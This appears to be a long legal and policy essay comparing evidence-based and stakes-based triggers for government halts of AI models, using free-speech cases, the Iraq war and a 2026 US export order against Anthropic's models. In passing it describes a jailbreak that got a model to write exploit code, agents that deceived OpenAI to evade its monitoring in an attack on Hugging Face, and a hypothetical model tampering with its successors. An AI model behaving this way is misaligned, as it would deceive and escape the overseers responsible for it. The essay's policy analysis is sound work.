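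Under earlier decisions, the government could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". In the appeals court, Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, reinterpreted that test to ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid it. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two, and Chief Justice Vinson's lead opinion adopted Hand's wording. Vinson reasoned that the government need not wait until a coup is about to begin and may prevent even an attempt that is bound to fail.

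Vinson never estimated how likely a revolution was. Justice Douglas, in dissent, thought American Communists had almost no following and called them "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas". Prosecutors then indicted more than a hundred lesser party officials before the Court narrowed the Smith Act in 1957.

A supporter of the stakes rule can fairly reply that the Court did only half the calculation. It should also have weighed how much imprisoning eleven men reduced the chance of a revolution against the damage to political debate. But the omission supports the critics too. The fall of the government was such a large harm that judges could treat everything else as minor, and Hand's formula did not require them to put a figure on any part of it.

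The Court abandoned this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence after he said at a rally that the Klan might have to take revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker intends to bring about "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The same test applies whether the speaker advocates a riot or a revolution, so the gravity of the harm no longer lowers the standard.

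The opinion is short and does not formally overrule *Dennis*, and other opinions explain the change better. In 1927 Justice Brandeis argued that the remedy for dangerous speech is more speech if there is time to answer it, so only an emergency justifies suppression. Douglas, agreeing with the result in *Brandenburg*, wrote that the threats in the earlier cases were "often loud but always puny", and that nervous judges had made them seem serious. A test that depends on how grave a danger seems gives the least protection when judges are frightened, which is when unpopular people most need it.

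The demand for imminence does not transfer well to AI. Brandeis's argument depends on having time to persuade people, but persuasion cannot stop a faulty model from passing its fault to a successor. By the time that harm was imminent, an order might be too late. Training a model is also not much like speaking at a rally. The demand for likelihood transfers better, because a frightened regulator can overestimate the danger from a model as easily as a frightened judge can overestimate the danger from a speaker.

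### The one percent doctrine

In the autumn of 2001, American officials learned that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Cheney added that the matter was not about finding "a preponderance of evidence".

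Treating a possible harm as certain is harsher than the stakes rule, which would count a 1% chance of harm as a hundredth of that harm. In the invented example, a 1% chance of a $100 billion harm justifies an audit, but a regulator who treated the harm as certain would impose a waiting period. For a 1% chance of a $10 trillion harm, the same mistake would lead the regulator to impose a halt instead of a waiting period.

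The response to the scientists was reasonable under almost any rule. Pakistan detained and questioned them, and the director of the CIA flew to Islamabad to press for more information. Those steps did very little harm compared with a nuclear attack. Suskind argues that the same thinking then helped lead the United States into war with Iraq.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country on the CIA's behalf, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, an important source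 on mobile biological laboratories, had invented his story.

Iraq is an imperfect test of the stakes rule, though critics of the rule often cite it. Cheney and other officials told the public there was no doubt that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, rather than a small chance. The evidence as the agencies presented it would have met a standard of more likely than not, so an evidence rule might have permitted the war as well. The war was partly the result of officials failing to check the evidence, and officials who have decided that a 1% chance is enough to act on have little reason to find out whether a defector is lying. Inspections, a milder measure than war, were also already working. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, had found no stockpiles, and wanted several more months to finish when the invasion ended their work.

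### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest AI case began on 12 June 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

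The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

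The government did not publish the letter or explain its reasons, but journalists obtained copies within days. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". But Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

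Anthropic said that officials had told it, only verbally, about a "jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used the technique to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to get code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit.

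David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account from Anthropic's (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said that the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

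Lutnick relied on export law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. It had sent such letters before, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the authority plausible while the letter was still secret. After the letter was published, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raised two doubts. First, Lutnick had cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet his order covered foreign nationals from every country. Second, someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. Cloud computing customers similarly use a machine without receiving it, and the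 department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

Six days after the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what "evidentiary thresholds" he had applied (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade officials to lift the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts called for its withdrawal.

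On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

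At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he did not describe that evaluation.

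### What secret reasons hide

The public record doesn't show why officials issued the June order. Critics could present it as an example of the stakes rule in operation, with an alarming description of harm, weak evidence and a drastic measure. Officials may have weighed expected harm and decided that even a small chance of a foreign cyberattack justified the order. But they may also have had strong secret evidence that would have satisfied an evidence rule, or they may have wanted to punish a company that the administration was already fighting in court. Each explanation fits what Lutnick and Kessler said in public.

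If Anthropic's tests were right, the stakes rule would have forbidden the order, because foreign intelligence services could have got the same help from models still on sale and cutting off Fable 5 would have prevented almost none of the harm. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the rule might have allowed it. An independent laboratory could probably have checked the disputed facts within days, but no neutral body published a finding while the models were offline. The Commerce Department's own testing centre did examine the safeguards, and according to Anthropic, its researchers found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong.

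Secrecy would defeat an evidence rule just as thoroughly. A statute could require near-certainty before any shutdown, but if only the official who signs the order sees the evidence, no one else can check whether it meets that standard. The June case is a good argument for disclosing the evidence to the company and an independent body. It can't show which trigger works better, because nobody outside the government knows which one officials applied.

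### Counting the harms of intervention

Defenders of the stakes rule often reply that it already limits the state, because an honest calculation includes the harm that intervention does. A halt delays useful products and also gives officials a power that they or their successors could abuse.

In the invented example, moving from a waiting period to a halt was worthwhile for a $10 trillion harm if the probability was above 1.6%. If lost benefits and the risk of abuse add $250 billion to the cost of the halt, the threshold rises to about 10%, so a calculation that counts only the developer's losses can leave out a lot. But if an official then raises the estimated harm to $100 trillion, the threshold falls back to about 1%. Because the added costs are fixed, they can't limit intervention if the estimated harm has no upper limit.

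However, the harm from intervention might grow with the state's power to intervene. A state that can switch off any AI company may be able to entrench itself for a very long time, and someone who counts the worst possible AI disaster should also count the worst possible government. Counting both is fairer, but it gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government after losing Fable 5 and called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). People describe runaway AI in the same language, and a regulator would have to discount such claims from both sides.

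The June order also harmed people whom a regulator could easily overlook. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order cut off cyber defenders in allied countries and that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Losing access may have made some computer systems less secure, the opposite of the order's apparent purpose. In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Justin Hendrix quotes the French politician Bruno Retailleau, who warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Officials in Washington don't suffer these harms and have little reason to look for them, so a rule that depends on counting them should give that task to someone else.

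### Choosing the mildest measure that works

The rule could also require regulators to choose the mildest sufficient measure. This would limit the stakes rule, because each effective mild measure makes it less useful to exaggerate the danger. Suppose that a new safeguard would prevent 99% of a $10 trillion harm. The remaining danger is $100 billion, and the hypothetical halt would again need a probability of 83%. To get the threshold back down to 0.83%, an official would have to claim that the original danger was $1 quadrillion.

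The June dispute ended with a measure of this kind. Anthropic built a better filter, and the government then lifted its order. Sacks says the government had asked for a fix before issuing the order, and Anthropic refused. If so, the order may have led Anthropic to build the filter. Anthropic says the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. A legislature can prevent this sort of dispute by requiring the regulator to make its first request in writing, with a deadline, and to keep the reply.

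A requirement to use the mildest sufficient measure is weakest where the feared harm is greatest, because its effect depends on what "sufficient" means. Officials who must reduce a danger to an acceptable level can often do so with an audit or a filter, but if they must eliminate it, they will reject every measure except a halt, since no filter is perfect. Anthropic thinks that making any model completely immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and complained that the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases if it applied to the whole industry. A statute with this requirement therefore has to say how much remaining risk is tolerable, or whoever describes the harm will also decide what is sufficient.

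### Expiry dates

Emergency powers often last longer than the emergency, so defenders suggest that every harsh order should expire unless the regulator renews it. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" and lasted 18 days because the government chose to lift it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented Legion, points out that the letter lifting the order set no criteria for reimposing the controls and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore cannot be sure that the restriction is over.

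An expiry date limits the damage from a single mistake, but a government can keep renewing a restriction, and can easily repeat the same frightening description of harm each time. American presidents have renewed the national emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 every year for more than two decades. Congress extended one of the surveillance powers from the same period several times, but let it lapse in 2020. This may be because a president can renew an emergency alone, while extending the surveillance power required a majority in both houses.

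For AI, an order would be harder to renew indefinitely if renewal required evidence the regulator lacked when it issued the order. A 30-day halt gives investigators time to test the model and interview staff. If they find nothing, the order should lapse, however severe the feared harm. But 30 days may be too short to find a well-hidden fault, so a legislature could let the regulator switch to a waiting period when the halt ends.

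Even a short order can do lasting damage. Legion argued that AI moves so quickly that a company can't make up what it loses while a model is unavailable. Anthropic's later success suggests that the 18 days did not ruin it, but its smaller customers may have been more vulnerable.

### Review by courts

Courts can stop an official who exaggerates only if they have the power to examine the evidence and enough time to do it. Neither condition held for the June order. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review. A company can probably still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't bring the ordinary claim that a decision was arbitrary. No judge ruled on the order. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and Legion sued but dropped its case once access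 returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

A separate dispute shows that judges can rule a government intervention unlawful when a case reaches them. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The company sued, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had acted unlawfully.

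Lin found that the whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials mainly feared that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company has no access to its models once the Pentagon has installed them, as the government eventually conceded. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had told it about their concerns before acting. The Constitution required them to give this notice because they had not shown any urgency.

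She also compared what officials said with what they did. Days before declaring Anthropic a danger, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. After the declaration, the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it. Lin concluded that nobody who feared sabotage would have behaved this way. A court could use the same method to test an alarming claim about an AI model without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If a government says a model could cause a disaster but keeps using it, the claim is probably not sincere.

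Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. It voted two to one to uphold a parallel Pentagon designation under a different statute (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered authorised and necessary. The two rulings don't strictly conflict, because the statutes differ. But a reasonable fear is a low standard that a regulator could meet for almost any powerful model.

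To be of much use, a court would have to hear a challenge to a halt within days, with a judge who can examine secret evidence in private. Anthropic got a temporary court order against the first designation after about four weeks, and Lin's final ruling took six months. The export order was over in less than three weeks. Judges also have to apply whatever test the law gives them. In *Dennis* they reviewed the case fully and upheld the convictions because the test let an enormous harm make up for weak evidence.

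### Adding an evidence floor

Only an evidence floor stops the threshold from falling as the stakes rise. If a halt requires at least a 20% probability, as in the hypothetical combined rule, a quadrillion-dollar disaster with a 19% probability doesn't justify one. An official can't justify a halt by making the disaster sound worse unless the evidence also gets stronger. Courts have imposed similar minimums in other fields.

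Requiring a minimum probability would give officials a reason to exaggerate the probability instead of the stakes. The confidence that intelligence agencies stated before the Iraq war would have met any reasonable minimum. The requirement therefore needs rules about what counts as evidence and who checks it. For a case like the June order, a statute could require the regulator to describe the dangerous capability in writing, test whether competing models have it too, and give the developer a day or two to respond unless the delay would be dangerous. Amazon's report would have been enough to start this process, but the outcome would have depended on tests that Anthropic and the government could have run together.

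The floor also blocks some justified halts, as in the worked comparison. A supporter of the stakes rule who accepts a floor concedes part of the objection by agreeing that the harshest measures shouldn't depend on expected harm alone.

### The charge of unlimited inaction

Supporters of the stakes rule can make the same kind of argument against the evidence rule. Suppose an audit requires a 30% probability of harm and the best estimate is 29%. The regulator cannot order the audit whether the harm would be $1 billion or $10 trillion, although the expected loss in the second case is $2.9 trillion. The expected loss that the rule permits has no upper limit, because the size of the harm never affects the decision. Whoever controls the evidence can then prevent intervention, and for AI that is usually the developer.

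Such a delay can last for decades, as it did with asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain did not regulate dust in asbestos factories until the early 1930s and did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. As with tobacco, an evidence rule applied honestly would have led to action sooner. But each government could give a respectable reason for waiting by demanding more proof, just as a government can give one for acting by describing a catastrophe.

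A company that loses its product to a needless order knows it has been harmed and can hire lawyers. People who will suffer from a future accident don't yet know they will be harmed, so nobody sues on their behalf, and officials who do nothing rarely have to defend that decision. This suggests that a regulator should have to give written reasons for ignoring a serious warning as well as for acting on one.

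A government without a clear rule can also do too much and too little at the same time. In June it shut down one company's models while leaving others on sale that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Later that month, OpenAI did limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Even so, the government either left most of a real danger in place or cut off hundreds of millions of people from Fable 5 without good reason.

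## How AI laws and bills set their triggers

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline using export rules that weren't written for AI safety. Legislators and companies are now writing triggers for AI. The European Union has a full set in force, California and New York have passed reporting laws, and in 2026 Anthropic, California's governor and members of Congress proposed much harsher measures. Most of these laws and proposals set a minimum size of harm and require one fixed kind of evidence, and the most disputed bill also requires the harm to be imminent. Hardly any require an official to weigh expected harm case by case.

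### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these companies' duties, mostly through its AI Office. Articles 90 to 93 give the Commission a set of increasingly strict measures.

| Article | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel sends the AI Office a formal alert | "Reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
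| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | The material is needed to check whether the company is complying |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model itself | The documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate, particularly after an alert |
| 93 | The Commission requests safeguards against a systemic risk | An evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about the risk |
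| 93 | The Commission requests that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |

The panel of independent experts must describe the facts and its reasons for concern in its alert, but "reason to suspect" is a low standard, close to the one for an American police stop. The Commission can request documents without any alert. An evaluation is more intrusive, because the AI Office may ask for access to the model and its source code. The Commission can ask for safeguards only if the evaluation found something serious. Up to this point the Act is a good example of the evidence rule, since harsher measures require better evidence and milder measures help produce that evidence.

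Every request under Article 93 must be "necessary and appropriate". The Act adds the condition about serious concern for safeguards, but not for restrictions or recalls, the most severe measures. Read literally, the Act requires better evidence for the Commission to request a new filter than to request a recall of the whole model.

Judges would probably not read the article that way, because a recall would still have to pass the necessity step of a proportionality test. The *Pfizer* judgment also forbids preventive measures based on conjecture. The case law therefore requires a minimum level of evidence that the article does not, which brings the top rung close to the combined rule. But until a court rules on a recall, neither the Commission nor the companies can know how much evidence is enough. Fines for ignoring a request can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is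 higher. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel or change any fine.

The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage for a danger to qualify. It defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable models and could significantly affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This gives the Commission a lot of discretion, though a larger danger does not lower the amount of evidence the Commission needs to require safeguards.

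The Commission's strongest power concerns the market, which is a bigger limitation for automated AI research. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so it might not cover a developer at all if the developer kept a new model to itself and used it only to build the next one. Article 93 also does not mention stopping a training run.

### California and New York

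Most American proposals now take their definition of catastrophe from California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

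This definition determines what large developers must assess, describe in their published safety frameworks and report, but it does not allow the state to stop anything. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the rules, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The duties apply to every large developer, whether or not anyone suspects it of anything, as defenders of a low bar for gathering information would want.

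SB 53 is weaker on near misses, which regulators need to hear about if they want early evidence. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have had to qualify in some other way, for example because the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

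New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In American law, whether a risk is unreasonable often depends on the kind of comparison Judge Hand made in the barge case, so this ban was probably the closest any state came to enacting the stakes rule. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it, leaving a law about disclosure.

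Illinois goes further. Its SB 315 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are routine, so no one has to produce evidence against a company first.

Whether these laws remain in force depends partly on Congress. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. OpenAI proposed a similar plan that month, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as putting the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the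 states. OpenAI's plan would keep the existing reports and audits but could prevent states from adding harsher measures later.

### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed giving a government agency power to block models. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It lists four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse.

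The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

| Violation | What the agency must establish |
|---|---|
| Missing documents | The developer did not complete and publish a required risk report, model report or outside evaluation |
| Unsuitable evaluator | The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough |
| Inadequate evaluation | The evaluator lacked the time or access to do a proper job |
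| Dangerous model | The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in use |

Only the last of these requires anyone to judge how dangerous the model is. An agency could prove the others from records, and a judge could check its findings without estimating the probability of a disaster. A developer that shut its evaluators out could lose the right to release new models even if nobody could show that the models were unsafe. A company that avoided finding out whether its models were dangerous could be restricted for that reason.

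The remedies are fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. They do not include a halt in training. Anthropic also offers legislators several optional safeguards against overreach. One would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Another would require the agency to sue for any remedy, except that it could impose a provisional one when a catastrophe was imminent. The provisional remedy would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set time. A third would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Under that rule, officials would have found it hard to justify restricting Fable 5 while comparable models stayed on sale.

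With these safeguards, the framework is an evidence rule. Once an evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe, it doesn't matter whether the catastrophe would kill a hundred people or a billion. If no evaluator has found one, the agency can't act on a smaller chance of a much larger harm, however worried its own staff are. Anthropic presents the blocking power as a range of options, so the framework could be made lighter or heavier.

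### The October draft bill

In October *Politico* obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a developer from releasing or using a model only where there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that it would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

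Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other part of the federal government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

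An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft bill represented the June framework, but the two differ. The bill no longer listed automated research among the dangers. The framework recommended that evaluators be financially independent of developers and suggested paying them from a common fund, while the bill let developers pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Most importantly, the framework required an imminent danger only for emergency remedies before a court ruling, and a finding of significant risk was enough for ordinary remedies. The bill required an imminent danger for the government to block a model at all.

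Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates strongly objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thinks Anthropic's bill arguably makes it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The June order gives that argument some support, because officials then needed only a letter.

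TechSpot's mockery was less fair. It joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently be fine, but a threshold for one drastic power doesn't make smaller harms acceptable, as the consultant Mark Neely points out. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) expects the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to matter more than the thresholds for damage and deaths. He is probably right, because any danger large enough to raise fears of extinction would easily pass the $1 billion mark, but the government might never be able to show that it was imminent.

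Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a standard high enough to prevent abuse but not so high that nobody could ever use the power. He described the aim as blocking a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That is a better test than the draft's, because a regulator can measure both today without predicting when a disaster will happen. He also said that the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, which seems to conflict with TechSpot's account of the ban on other agencies.

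Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, since some AI mistakes may be impossible to undo. He accepted that officials could abuse this power, or merely threaten to use it. But he noted that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information, so the draft would set a demanding test and provide only weak means of meeting it.

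Amodei has since conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as something like a complete bill, and that the text's limits on state law were too broad. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 7 December, translates the post in which he wrote this. He had not read the text himself because he did not see it as a serious attempt to pass a law. He expects to support future bills or seek changes to them depending on how well they fit his November proposals.

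He still supported going through a court. He argued that an agency that can block models at will often doesn't need a rigorous process and may approve more of them, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be stricter. This is plausible, and OSHA did have to improve its evidence after the benzene decision. However, he gave no examples, and courts can also make agencies timid. Even if he is right, his argument supports having a judge review the evidence but doesn't explain why the evidence must show imminent harm.

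### What "imminent" does

An imminence requirement concerns how soon a harm would happen, so a regulator can have excellent evidence that the harm would be large and likely and still fail to meet it. Suppose examiners establish that a model has been tampering with its successors, and that this will probably lead to a catastrophe in about two years. The regulator could act if the law required showing only that the danger was more likely real than not, but if the law also required showing that it was imminent, the regulator could not act unless the judge was willing to interpret "imminent" loosely.

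The model's successors would inherit the fault. A month before the catastrophe, the developer might already have trained several successors, using each to build the next, so withdrawing the original model would accomplish little. SB 53's definition has a related gap because it counts only harm from a single incident. A model that did $50 million of damage in each of 30 separate incidents would cause $1.5 billion of harm without reaching the threshold.

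Dangers that compound quickly can also require a regulator to act before they seem imminent. Suppose a danger doubles every month until it becomes catastrophic. One month beforehand it is halfway there, and four months beforehand it is only about 6% of the way. If testing the model and going to court take four months, the regulator must begin at 6%, when few judges would call the danger imminent. Four months is not unusually slow. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in July appeared about 16 weeks later.

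"Imminent" has a more useful meaning in the two fields of American law that Cimino mentioned as models. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the government can ask a court to stop work if a danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement procedure could remove it. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical risk as imminent if the injury is likely to occur before a final rule could protect people. Under both laws, imminence depends on how long the ordinary process would take, so a harm that is a year away can be imminent if that process takes two years.

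An AI statute could adopt this meaning by defining a danger as imminent if waiting for the ordinary procedure would probably make an order ineffective. For the tampering model, the deadline would be the start of its successor's training, not the eventual catastrophe. A regulator can usually find out when a training run will begin, which is much easier than forecasting a disaster. Germany's Constitutional Court similarly accepted in the dragnet case that a danger could be specific even if nobody knew when the harm would occur.

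Without such a definition, judges would have to guess what the legislature meant. The outline of a proposed SAFE AI Act has the same problem. It refers to "serious and immediate danger", and "immediate" is even harder to apply to a danger that is still building up.

Imminence works better as a reason to move faster than as a condition for acting. SB 53 shortens a reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours when a risk is imminent, and Anthropic's June framework allows provisional remedies in such cases before a court has ruled. Under workplace law, a judge can issue an order without first hearing the employer, but the order lasts no more than five days. This is fairly close to what Mowshowitz wants, with a limit on how long the government can act before it has to prove its case.

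### Imminence as a guard against pretext

The main argument for keeping the requirement to show that harm is close is that officials abuse vague powers, and a company can't defend itself against something that might happen in 2035. To meet the requirement, an official must identify a particular model, a capability and a way for the harm to occur soon. The secretary's letter about Fable 5 contained very little of this. *Brandenburg* protects unpopular speakers with a similar requirement.

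Claims about the near future are also easier to check. If a regulator tells a court that a model will probably enable a major attack within 30 days, and similar models remain available elsewhere without any attack, the court has some evidence that the regulator's predictions are unreliable. It would have to wait years to check a prediction about the next decade. This advantage is weaker when the order covers every comparable model, because the regulator can then argue that the order prevented an attack.

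The requirement would not stop a determined official, though, because someone willing to exaggerate the size of a danger can also exaggerate how close it is. Most of the protection comes from having to present evidence to an independent judge, and a statute can require that for distant dangers too. The equal-treatment safeguard in Anthropic's framework addresses pretext more directly, since an official who wants to punish one company would have to impose the same restriction on its equally capable rivals.

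The case for requiring imminence is stronger when a milder measure is available. If the harm is two years away, the government has time for audits and safeguards, and it is fair to ask why it needs to stop a company now. But the necessity step in a proportionality test already covers this question, without assuming that the milder measure will work. A strict imminence requirement would prevent a halt even if an audit had already shown that no safeguard could fix the model.

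### Why the waiting period needs no evidence about a particular model

Under Amodei's November proposal, a developer that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The regulator would not need to show in each case that the model was faulty or likely to cause harm, or that any harm was imminent.

A road speed limit works the same way. A police officer has to prove how fast a car was going, not that the driver was about to crash, because the legislature has already decided that fast driving is dangerous enough in general to justify a limit for everyone, including drivers who would have been safe. Amodei's reasoning about automated research is similarly general. In September he argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The danger he has in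 mind comes from the speed of the whole research loop, which a model without faults increases as much as a faulty one.

An automatic wait also gives testers time to look for faults before the developer puts a new model to work on its successor. If the wait began only once the regulator had evidence about the new model, the developer could already have started using it that way. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model on similar grounds. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

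The proposal is therefore a stakes rule that the legislature would apply once, in advance, much like the standing rule in the worked comparison. It leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it burdens every developer, including the careful ones, and a clean test result does not shorten the wait.

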